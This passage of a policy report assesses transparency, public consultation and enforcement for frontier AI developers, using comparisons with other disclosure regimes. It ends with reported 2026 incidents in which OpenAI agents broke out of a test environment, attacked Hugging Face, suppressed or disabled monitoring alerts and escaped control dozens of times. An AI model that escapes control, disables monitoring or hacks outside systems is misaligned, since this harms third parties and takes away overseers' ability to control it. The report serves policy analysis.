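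Large numbers of comments do not solve this problem. In *Lost in the Flood?* (2020), Steven Balla and colleagues examined more than 1,000 mass comment campaigns aimed at the Environmental Protection Agency and found that they had limited influence. The campaigns consisted mostly of short form letters. An agency must justify its rule with evidence, not a count of comments, so it can do little with ten thousand copies of the same opinion.

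Comments submitted to a public consultation may be fake. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal the net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from favoring some traffic. The New York Attorney General reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. The broadband industry had funded a campaign that produced about 8.5 million comments, many in the names of real people who had never agreed to comment. The marketing firms hired for the campaign carried out the fraud, and the Attorney General did not find that the broadband companies knew of it. A 19-year-old college student who opposed the repeal used software to file about 7.7 million comments under invented names.

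All this happened before language models could easily write a different letter for each invented person. An AI developer that opened a comment form today would have to verify who was writing or disregard how many people appeared to hold each view.

A randomly chosen panel avoids most of this trouble because nobody can flood it. But its members are less likely than evaluators or security researchers to notice a loophole in a definition. A developer could use open comments to find mistakes and a panel to learn what ordinary people think is acceptable. The panel would need members from more than one country, since people everywhere would bear the risk.

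A developer should not wait a month for comments before fixing a dangerous gap in its safety framework. American agencies sometimes put an urgent rule into force at once and take comments afterwards. Developers could do the same when they strengthen a framework, but consult before weakening one.

### Technical thresholds and acceptable risk

The main argument against consulting the public is that most people cannot judge technical thresholds. They don't know whether a model's score on a biology test means it could help someone make a weapon, and the company may have to keep the test questions secret, so the public's answers would be guesses. Worse, a company could defend a badly chosen threshold by pointing out that the public had approved it.

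This is right about the science, but a threshold also includes a judgment about how much danger is acceptable. OpenAI's entry for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* describes sorting risks into those that are acceptable, need mitigation, or are unacceptable. Engineers can estimate how likely a disaster is, but their training gives them no special authority to decide what chance of disaster other people should have to live with.

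Britain consulted on this kind of question for nuclear power. After a long inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, the Health and Safety Executive published *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* in 1988, invited comments, and published a revision in 1992. The document proposed that nobody living near a large industrial plant should face more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of dying because of it, and treated a chance of about 1 in a million per year as broadly acceptable. Specialists still decided whether a particular reactor met the limits.

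People's views on risk can change with the wording of the question. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981) asked people to choose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600. When the options were described in terms of lives saved, 72 percent chose the program that would certainly save 200 people, but only 22 percent chose it when the same options were described in terms of deaths. A developer could get the answer it wanted by choosing the wording, so somebody independent should write the questions and present each risk both ways.

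OpenAI's leaders have proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing a limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, adds that OpenAI thinks society should decide how far AI may go. That question suits public consultation, but the choice of tests used to set the limits doesn't. OpenAI would use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, along with other tests.

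Asking the public which perplexity value should count as the limit would be a poor consultation question, because even a specialist could not answer it well until OpenAI shared more information. OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that the values are hard to compare between companies and miss some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. The published values also come from OpenAI's internal code, and InfoCom reports that outsiders therefore cannot verify them.

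A much better question would be "How well must a company be able to monitor its models before it trains a more capable one?" OpenAI wants the first limit to focus on monitoring, which it says gets harder as models improve. A panel would need a concrete case, such as one in which outside testers stage 100 attempts by a model to hide a forbidden action and the company's monitoring catches 95. The company could stop training until its monitoring catches 99, continue but keep the new model inside the company, or continue as planned.

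Panel members would need to hear what the five missed attempts could have led to, how much a delay would cost, and what other developers are doing. They could then choose an option and explain why without knowing how the monitoring works. If most of them wanted the company to stop and the company continued anyway, it would have to publish its reasons. Specialists would still have to judge whether the 100 staged attempts resembled anything a real model would try.

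## What other mandatory disclosure regimes achieved

A published framework or a citizens' panel matters only if it changes how developers behave. The laws on AI developers are too new to show whether they have this effect. But governments have required mine owners, water utilities, restaurants and retailers to publish information for much longer, and researchers have measured the results.

Most of the disclosure duties that changed companies' conduct required them to publish their breaches of an existing safety standard, while those that mainly produced documents let companies describe their own efforts, as AI safety frameworks do.

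### Mine safety records in financial reports

An explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010. Congress responded by adding section 1503 to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about banks. The section requires mine owners registered with the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to list their serious safety citations, proposed penalties and deaths in their quarterly and annual reports. Most owners must also file a separate notice within four business days after a federal inspector issues an "imminent danger order".

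All of this was already public. Federal inspectors must visit underground mines at least four times a year and surface mines at least twice, and their agency had been posting the results online since 2000. But its website ranked only about 54,500th in the United States, and outsiders who wanted a company's overall record had to compile it mine by mine.

Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, tested what happens when companies report public information to investors. They compared mines owned by the 151 companies under the disclosure rule with mines whose owners were not registered with the SEC. After the rule took effect, citations per hour of inspection fell about 11 percent and injuries fell 13 percent at the covered mines relative to the others. But covered coal mines also produced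 less per hour worked, which raised their labor costs by about 0.9 percent of revenue.

The disaster itself might have frightened large public companies more than small private ones. To check this, Christensen and colleagues examined a 2006 mine safety law that also followed fatal accidents but applied to every mine. The two groups reacted to that law in the same way, and their safety records had followed similar trends for the decade before the 2010 rule. Mine operators report injuries themselves, so underreporting could explain part of the fall in injuries, but it would not explain the fall in citations, which inspectors write.

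Investors probably made the difference. Share prices fell by an average of 0.41 percent after a danger notice, and mutual funds cut their holdings, especially funds that advertised socially responsible investing. Both reactions were weaker when a citation appeared only on the agency's website. Inspectors were already producing relevant, reliable information, and the rule brought it to the attention of investors who could influence the companies.

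### Drinking water reports

In 1996 Congress amended the Safe Drinking Water Act to make water utilities report to their customers every year, starting with 1998. The report must list any violation of federal standards and explain how it could affect health. Utilities with up to 500 customers need only supply the report on request. Larger ones must publish it, for instance in a local newspaper. Those with at least 10,000 customers must mail it, and those with at least 100,000 must also post it online.

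Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, followed 517 Massachusetts water systems from 1990 to 2003. They found that the duty to mail reports cut total violations at the larger utilities by 30 to 44 percent. In a national study, *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022) matched utilities subject to each disclosure requirement with similar ones that were not. Disclosure reduced violations of health standards by about 33 percent, and the effect lasted at least four years. Whether a utility published the report seemed to matter more than how, since the evidence for any extra effect from mailing it or posting it online was weaker.

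Customers may have had little to do with it. Nearly every utility is a monopoly in its area, so customers cannot switch. They can buy bottled water, but Baker and colleagues estimate that drinking accounts for only about 3 percent of household water use. They can also complain to local politicians, but if public pressure had caused the effect, one might expect it to vary with customers' income or politics, and it did not. The researchers think the most likely explanation is that utilities learned from measuring and reporting their own performance and then improved their processes. They had no data on those processes, so they could not test this.

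If this is right, a disclosure duty can work without a competent outside reader or anyone with leverage over the company, because the company's own managers read the report. For example, a developer that has to write down who can stop a release may discover that it has never decided. This would be worth having even though it isn't external scrutiny.

The water figures have weaknesses. The Government Accountability Office estimated that states correctly reported only 76 percent of health violations to the federal database. Earlier research in Massachusetts found that some utilities timed or chose their samples to avoid detecting a violation. The only gaming Baker and colleagues could check for was whether utilities reduced one kind of violation by committing more of another, which was possible because disinfectant kills microbes but leaves by-products that may cause cancer. They found no sign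 of this.

### Los Angeles restaurant grades

Los Angeles County's restaurant hygiene grades are the standard example of successful disclosure. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. Within a month the county voted to make restaurants display their latest inspection grade in the window, and the rule took effect in January 1998.

In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie found that the grade cards raised restaurants' hygiene scores by about 5 percent. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to its score. Afterwards, a restaurant with an A earned about 5 percent more than it would have with a B.

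Higher scores could mean that kitchens were cleaner or that inspectors had become reluctant to give a damaging B. To separate the two, Jin and Leslie checked hospital records and found that admissions for foodborne illness had fallen 20 percent compared with the rest of California. Nearly thirty jurisdictions adopted restaurant grades after the study appeared, and officials or commentators cited the illness finding in 61 percent of the policy debates that later researchers examined.

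Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader dispute the finding that restaurant hygiene grades reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness in Los Angeles. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), they extended the hospital data from 5 years to 26. They found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had struck the south of the state in the years before grading began, and that admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since 1994. The original method also showed nearly the same "effect" in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. The effect disappeared when they corrected a flaw in the statistical model.

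In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion but accepted that the fall in Los Angeles did not differ significantly from the fall in the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighboring counties too. Some restaurant chains may well have cleaned all their kitchens in the region, but this would not explain a fall that began four years before the grades existed.

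Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the results on scores and revenue, so it still seems likely that diners noticed the grades and restaurants tried to get better ones. But without the hospital result, nobody knows whether fewer people got sick. Ho's earlier paper *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), a study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, had already found problems in other places. In San Diego almost every restaurant got an A, and in New York inspectors differed so much that the grades were unreliable. A single letter grade for AI developers would put the same pressure on the graders, with far more money at stake.

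### Modern slavery statements in Britain and Australia

Since 2015, Britain's Modern Slavery Act has required businesses with a turnover above £36 million to publish an annual statement on what they have done to keep slavery and trafficking out of their operations and supply chains. The law lists topics that a statement "may" cover, so a company can lawfully omit all of them. It can also state that it has taken no steps. A minister can ask a court to order a company to publish, but no minister ever has, according to *Modern Slavery Act*, a briefing by the law firm Travers Smith.

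The *Independent Review of the Modern Slavery Act* estimated that over a third of eligible firms were not complying. In an extract published by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, it attributes this partly to the lack of penalties and to confusion about the rules. The University of Liverpool's *Transparency in Supply Chains (TISC)* scored firms' published statements against 42 criteria. According to the university's summary, firms reported very little meaningful action on their supply chains and little of the investigation needed before such action.

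Modern slavery statements may be becoming less informative. Osborne Clarke's *Why are fewer businesses setting goals to combat modern slavery?* (2025) cites government data showing that just over half of the businesses included goals in 2024–25, down from more than three-quarters in 2023. The law firm suggests that companies fear a detailed statement will embarrass them if someone later finds abuses. It also points out that a company that discovers slavery is expected to help fix the problem rather than just drop the supplier, which gives it a reason not to look. AI developers have a similar incentive, because a test that reveals a dangerous capability can oblige them to add safeguards or delay a release.

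Australia's 2018 act goes further by making the topics mandatory for companies with revenue above A$100 million, but this did not help much at first. *Paper Promises?*, by a group of academics and campaigners (copy from Human Trafficking Search), found that companies' first statements covered an average of only 59 percent of the mandatory criteria, and that 23 percent of companies covered them all.

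A year later the same group checked whether companies had kept the promises in their first statements. Human Rights Law Centre's *New report shows companies failing to act on modern slavery* (2022) reports that companies had not fulfilled 56 percent of them. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, which also published the results, adds that 43 percent of companies still failed to identify obvious risks and that two in three were not taking effective action. The share taking some effective action had risen slightly. The group favored stricter laws, and because it judged companies by their own statements, it could have missed work they did not write about. But checking last year's promises against this year's statement takes few resources, and nobody does it systematically for AI frameworks.

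Both governments have decided that statements are not enough. In June 2026 British ministers introduced a bill that would make six topics mandatory, set a deadline and allow fines of up to 1 percent of turnover or £1 million, whichever is higher. BIICL, a legal research institute, says these would be the first substantial changes to the reporting duty. A company with no policy on a topic would have to say so and explain why, and whoever signs the statement would have to declare it accurate to the best of their knowledge. Australia's experience suggests that the mandatory topics alone would achieve little, so most of the benefit would have to come from the fines and the signed declaration.

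Australia announced a larger change the following month. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), the government plans to make it a crime for a large company to fail to prevent slavery in its supply chain, with a defense for companies that took "reasonable steps". It also wants civil penalties for breaking the existing reporting duties. *Strengthening Australia's response to modern slavery in supply chains*, from the Attorney-General's Department, asks for public comment on the scope of the offense.

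### Conflict minerals

The Dodd-Frank Act's section on conflict minerals, Section 1502, achieved much less than its section on mine safety. Armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo have made money from tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold. Section 1502 requires companies registered with the SEC to find out whether any of these minerals in their products come from Congo or its neighbors. A company whose minerals may come from there must investigate further and report on its suppliers.

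An electronics company can be many steps removed from a mine, so it mostly sends questionnaires to its suppliers, who ask their own suppliers. *Challenges for Global Supply Chain Sustainability* (Yong Kim and Gerald Davis, 2016) studied the first reports and found that almost 80 percent of companies admitted they could not determine where their minerals came from. Only 1 percent could certify that their products were conflict-free. In 2017 the SEC's staff announced they would not recommend enforcement action against companies that skipped the fuller investigation.

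In October 2024, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo, and it linked the rule to a spread of violence around small, informal gold mines. Gold is easy to smuggle and hard to trace, so armed groups had reason to move toward it. *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?* (2017), by Dominic Parker and Bryan Vadheim, similarly found that the law increased looting of civilians, probably because militias that had lived by taxing tin and tantalum mines lost that income. Congo's government also banned mining in the east for about six months from September 2010, so researchers cannot easily separate the law's effects from those of the ban.

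The rule fails several of the five conditions. Most companies did not know the facts they had to publish, and readers could not check what was published. Even a perfect report would have put pressure on manufacturers rather than on the militias causing the harm, which do not report to the SEC. AI disclosure has an advantage here because the company that publishes the framework also controls the model.

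### Hiring algorithms in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, as written, looks stronger than most disclosure laws. An employer that relies heavily on an automated tool to choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

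The audit produces a standard number called an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool passes 30 percent of women and 40 percent of men, the ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. Anyone could compare two employers' ratios if both published them.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. They found only 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially" assist or replace human judgment, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders cannot tell whether a company is breaking the law or is not covered by it.

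The city made little effort to find violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the agency responsible for enforcement. The agency had received only two complaints in two years, and operators at the city's helpline sent three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the wrong place. The agency had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

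AI developers have some of the same freedom, since each judges for itself whether an edit to its framework is "material" under SB 53. xAI did not explain the changes it made in June 2026, so readers face the same uncertainty.

### Risk assessments under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) is the closest comparison with AI safety frameworks because it combines self-written risk assessments, outside audits and redacted publication. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok and Google Search. Every year, their operators must assess whether these services could spread illegal content, distort elections, harm children or cause other "systemic risks". They must also assess these risks before launching a feature that could seriously affect them.

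Each platform hires and pays an auditor to check its compliance once a year. The platform must publish its risk assessment and the audit within three months of receiving the audit report. It can leave out confidential information and security weaknesses, but it must send the European Commission the full version and the reasons for each omission. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover.

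The first reports appeared in November 2024, but some of the assessments in them dated from 2023 and covered services that had since changed. In March 2025 a coalition of civil society groups published an initial analysis of this round. The coalition criticized the platforms for concentrating on what users post and giving too little attention to risks from the design of their own services, especially recommendation systems. It also found little sign that the platforms had consulted the people at risk. The platforms described many safeguards but gave little data to show that any of them worked. SaferAI's researchers found a similar fault in AI frameworks, which seldom contain measurable targets for safeguards.

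The Commission has started to use the assessments as evidence. In July 2025 it reached a preliminary finding that the shopping platform Temu had not properly assessed the risk of illegal products on its site. Temu's assessment relied on general information about the industry and included little about its own marketplace. The Commission's mystery shoppers found that customers were very likely to come across products that broke EU rules, such as unsafe baby toys. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how features such as endless scrolling could harm users' health. Companies can respond to preliminary findings before the Commission imposes any penalty.

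In January 2026, after users of X had generated sexualized images of real people with its chatbot Grok, the European Commission began investigating whether X had assessed the risks of Grok's features before adding them to the platform. An outsider comparing X's published reports could have noticed an omission, but only the Commission could demand the internal documents.

Enforcement has been slow, and the first fine under the act was for other failings. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to outside researchers. It is too early to know whether the assessments have made any platform safer. The Temu case does show how a weak self-assessment can become useful. Once the company had described the risks in writing, officials with the power to investigate could check that description, and the difference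 between it and what they found became evidence.

### What the successful regimes had in common

The table compares the regimes with AI safety frameworks under the American state laws.

| Regime | Standard that the disclosed facts refer to | Who records the facts | Reader with power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine safety records | Federal safety rules | Federal inspectors | Investors | Fewer citations and injuries |
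| Drinking water reports | Federal health standards | The utility takes samples | Unclear, perhaps the utility's managers | Fewer violations |
| Restaurant grades | County hygiene code | County inspectors | Diners | Higher scores, effect on illness disputed |
| Modern slavery statements | None for checking supply chains | The company | Almost nobody | Mostly documents |
| Conflict minerals reports | None | The company, from its suppliers | Investors, in principle | No reduction in violence found |
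| Local Law 144 audits | None, since a poor ratio breaks no rule in this law | An auditor the employer hires | A city agency that seldom acted | Few published audits |
| DSA risk assessments | A broad duty to reduce risks | The platform, then an auditor it hires | The European Commission | Vague reports, some enforcement |
| AI safety frameworks | The developer's own promises | The developer | State officials | Not yet known |

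The first three regimes rely on a standard that someone other than the company wrote. A mine owner that reports twelve serious citations has admitted to breaking the law twelve times, and a reader needs no expertise to know that this is bad. But a reader of a slavery statement has to decide what a responsible retailer should have done before judging whether this one did it. Disclosure seems to work best when it is added to regulation, though lawmakers often use it instead.

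Standardized disclosures also let readers compare companies, but the figures can be false. American nutrition labels list the same kinds of figures for every food, and manufacturers supply them. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random samples in 1994, it found that 48 percent of products had inaccurate vitamin A and C content on their labels. According to Shen and colleagues, the federal agencies then stopped checking labels this way. From 1998 to 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

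An outside record can be useful even if it is incomplete. Water utilities take their own samples, and some have cheated, but the standards define what counts as a violation and the states keep years of violation records. A utility that wanted to hide a problem had to falsify or manipulate a measurement, which is harder and riskier than leaving a topic out of a narrative disclosure.

The regimes differ most in who reads the information. Investors, diners and perhaps managers each seem to have prompted organisations to respond, so no particular audience is essential. Modern slavery statements had many potential readers, and campaigners read them closely, but those readers could do little more than publish a critical report.

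### How safety frameworks compare

Safety frameworks lack most of these features. The American state laws mostly hold a developer to a standard it wrote itself, and they do not require it to publish its breaches. A rule copied from mine-safety disclosure would make each developer list every departure from its framework, with the date, the model and what the developer did afterwards. This would give developers another reason to promise little, unless the state set some minimum promises.

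The nearest equivalent to a mine citation is a serious safety incident. But SB 53 calls for California's annual incident report to anonymize and aggregate the information, so readers will learn how many incidents happened but not which companies had them. Investors could not have used a national total of mine citations to identify dangerous mining companies and sell their shares.

Some useful numbers would be easy to standardize now. A developer could publish how many working days outside evaluators had with each model before release, since the EU Code already recommends at least twenty. The evaluators could contradict a false figure. A developer could also publish how many weeks it used a model internally before anyone outside tested it. Neither number measures the chance of a catastrophe, but readers could compare them across companies, which they cannot do with thresholds that each company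 defines differently.

If Anthropic and OpenAI go ahead with their stock market listings, their disclosures will be read by shareholders with power over the companies. Congress could extend the mine safety rule to AI by requiring listed developers to include incidents and regulators' findings in their financial reports. The mining study suggests that this could change developers' conduct even if the same facts were already on a government website.

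Investors might react differently to AI disclosures, however. A danger order can cost shareholders money by closing a mine, but a finding that a model is unusually good at breaking into computers might make the model look more valuable. Shareholders are more likely to worry about incidents, which can lead to lawsuits such as California's case against OpenAI. A reporting rule would therefore probably do more to prevent visible accidents than to make companies cautious about capabilities that customers want.

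### Limits of the comparison

Researchers could measure the effect of water reports because the United States has tens of thousands of water systems, some of which fell under weaker rules. SaferAI found only twelve AI developers with frameworks to score. The leading ones operate in California and face the same laws, so researchers have no similar group of unregulated developers to compare them with. Even a large improvement at one company could have many causes other than disclosure.

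Catastrophes are also too rare to show whether a disclosure law prevents them. Suppose that each of ten developers had a 1 in 100 chance of causing a disaster in any year, and that a disclosure law halved it. On average, there would be about one disaster every ten years without the law and one every twenty years with it. Researchers would need many decades to detect the difference. They will have to study more frequent events, such as models escaping from test environments or companies skipping promised evaluations, without knowing how well these predict a disaster. Similarly, the mining study found fewer citations and injuries but could not show that the rule prevented another disaster like Upper Big Branch.

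The evidence that some disclosure regimes failed is weaker than the evidence that others succeeded. Researchers compared mines and water systems that had to disclose with ones that had weaker duties or none. For modern slavery statements, they mostly scored the documents, and a company with a poor statement may still have dropped an abusive supplier. Travers Smith thinks the British law at least made managers consider a risk they had given low priority, an effect that scoring the statements would not measure.

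AI also changes faster than mines or water pipes. A threshold that lawmakers set today, such as a score on a particular test, could be meaningless in two years because every new model passes. Drinking water law has dealt with a slower version of this problem by keeping the reporting duty stable while regulators update the standards. The original act covered 22 contaminants, and by 2021 the federal list had grown to more than 90. A law on AI developers could fix the duty to publish results and let an agency revise the list of tests every year.

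## Who checks the disclosures and who can punish false ones

A developer that has to publish test results can publish false ones, or describe a safeguard that it never switched on. The people best placed to notice usually have no power to punish the company, and the officials who do have that power rely mostly on information the company gives them.

| Who | What they can see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
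| California's Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Pass some reports on, but not fine anyone |
| California's Attorney General | Tips, public documents and whatever a subpoena produces | Sue for penalties and court orders |
| European AI Office | Unredacted frameworks and, on demand, the models themselves | Fine a developer or restrict a model |
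| Illinois auditors, from 2028 | The developer's records and internal controls | Write a report that the developer must publish, with redactions |
| Embedded assessors | The models, data and staff that the developer agrees to | Publish within agreed limits |
| Employees | Often everything in their own area | Report to officials, with some legal protection |
| Journalists | Public records and what people tell them | Publish |
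| Courts | Documents and testimony that the parties must produce | Order changes and impose penalties |

### What officials can do under each law

Under SB 53, California can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer. Violations include failing to publish a required document, report a serious incident, or follow the company's own framework, and making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. Only the Attorney General can sue, so a researcher who catches a false claim has to persuade that office to act.

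For a company above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, a single maximum penalty is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The total could be much higher if a company commits several violations, but the law has no rule for counting them. A company that skipped a promised test might have committed one violation, or one for every model it should have tested. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers weakened the law after lobbying by the technology industry.

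In Illinois, a developer will have to publish a summary of each annual audit and a redacted copy of the report. An auditor with access to internal records could discover that a promised test never took place, while someone reading only the framework could not. But the audit may come months after the developer releases a model, and the auditor cannot fine anyone.

The European AI Office has the strongest formal powers. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents, test a model itself, require safeguards, and restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $20 billion in turnover could face a fine of $600 million. A company can also be fined for giving the Office incorrect or misleading information. The Office has had these powers only since August 2026, and the European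 Commission took more than two years to issue its first fine under the Digital Services Act.

Nobody can sue a company for breaking the White House accord, but the accord can still affect what companies do. OpenAI said its new outside assessments supported its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If a company falsely told the public that it was following the accord, a state could treat that claim as deceptive under ordinary consumer protection law.

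### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first well-known accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026 and treated it as "High" in cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework therefore required safeguards against misbehavior by the model, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. It said OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards and so had violated its own framework, which SB 53 prohibits.

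OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied. It said a model needed those safeguards only if it combined high cyber capability with the ability to work independently for long periods. The company said its tests and internal experts had not found the latter ability in this model. It also said the framework's wording was ambiguous.

The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. If the office investigated and agreed with OpenAI, it had no duty to announce that, so outsiders might never learn which interpretation was right.

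This is a weakness in a law that lets companies write their own rules. OpenAI wrote the sentence, interpreted it, and judged whether the model met the condition. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 has no such rule. OpenAI could also have avoided the dispute by rewriting the sentence before the release and publishing a justification within 30 days. An official body that answered such questions in public would help careful developers too, because they would know in advance what their promises required.

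### Who revealed what about the Hugging Face attack

From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. According to METR's August investigation, about 700 agents took part. Information about the attack and OpenAI's monitoring came out in stages.

| Date in 2026 | Who disclosed it | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Somebody had broken into its systems |
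| 21 July | OpenAI | Its own agents were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research | Detailed accounts of the attack |
| Early October | OpenAI | Agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring |
| 22 October | METR and Redwood Research | Their review had found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring system |
| Early November | OpenAI | Its research suggested that more capable models are harder to supervise |
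| 16 November | California's Attorney General | OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing |

The victim, which could examine its own systems, disclosed the attack first. Nobody could have discovered it by reading OpenAI's framework, and no regulator or auditor was monitoring the test. OpenAI then disclosed a lot, including that one of its monitors had not been running.

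That admission matters because California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran its tests under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. If OpenAI had other oversight in place, its assurances might have been true even though one monitor was off. It will therefore matter exactly what OpenAI said, when it said it, and which tests it was describing.

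SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the attack to the state. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but three of the four kinds the law defines involve deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It excludes behavior in an evaluation designed to elicit that deception. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, so the exclusion might not apply, but the company could still argue that the attack did not increase the risk of a catastrophe. The law's narrow definition of harm could therefore let a developer leave a very serious warning sign unreported.

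In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had opposed the law before it passed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

### The investigations and California's lawsuit

Officials in other states acted before California sued. In August, a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). They also told the company to stop the tests that had led to the hacking until it could show it could run them responsibly. Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether it had broken the state's law on deceptive trade practices (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation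 Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

Bonta opened a formal investigation in September. Around the start of October he served a subpoena that also covered other cybersecurity incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

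California's lawsuit against OpenAI makes two claims, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The first is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing. The second is that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning it endangers a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

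Neither claim is brought directly under SB 53. SB 53 could still support the first claim, because the Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff rely on a breach of another law. But *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* (Lansing, 2026) quotes a passage of the complaint in which the state describes the action as one to enforce its consumer protection laws and end a public nuisance. The case therefore depends heavily on what OpenAI told the public, and much less on SB 53, which was meant to govern such statements.

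Bonta had good reasons to prefer the older Unfair Competition Law. SB 53's ban on false statements covers only catastrophic risk and the framework, and it has a good-faith exception. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a statement on any subject can be unlawful if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company did not intend it to. That law also lets a judge order a company to change its practices, while SB 53 provides only for penalties. The state wants court orders, the return of money or property OpenAI gained through unfair competition, and the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct.

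The penalty is $2,500 for each defendant per violation, so it would take 400 violations to match one maximum penalty under SB 53. California courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. Johnson & Johnson had to pay about $302 million on that basis in a case about misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

OpenAI denies stonewalling the state and says it has briefed Bonta's office several times. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The company also says it has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging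 Face attack. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but the number refers to OpenAI's own reports of losing control of agents during testing. Nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks, and some of the cases may have been minor. In one case that the state considers serious, OpenAI's models allegedly obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June. Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered the office's detailed questions about such incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

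OpenAI's transparency about the Hugging Face attack therefore partly addresses the state's complaint. OpenAI published far more about that attack than most companies would, but the public still can't tell whether the other cases were harmless mistakes or near disasters.

A court could get that information. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), Stanford law professor Daniel Ho says the lawsuit could lead a judge to order better monitoring. He says it could also produce a fuller account of events through discovery, the stage when each side must hand over evidence. Myrow adds that the public may not get this account if the parties settle before trial. The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating the industry, but its inquiries can take years.

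Investors may eventually be able to sue too. If a company's registration statement for a share sale contains a materially false claim, buyers of those shares can generally sue the company without proving intent to mislead. Anthropic has already filed such a statement, so its lawyers have a strong reason to check every safety claim in it. A false claim in a safety framework on a company's website carries less risk of such a suit.

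### What protects an employee who speaks up

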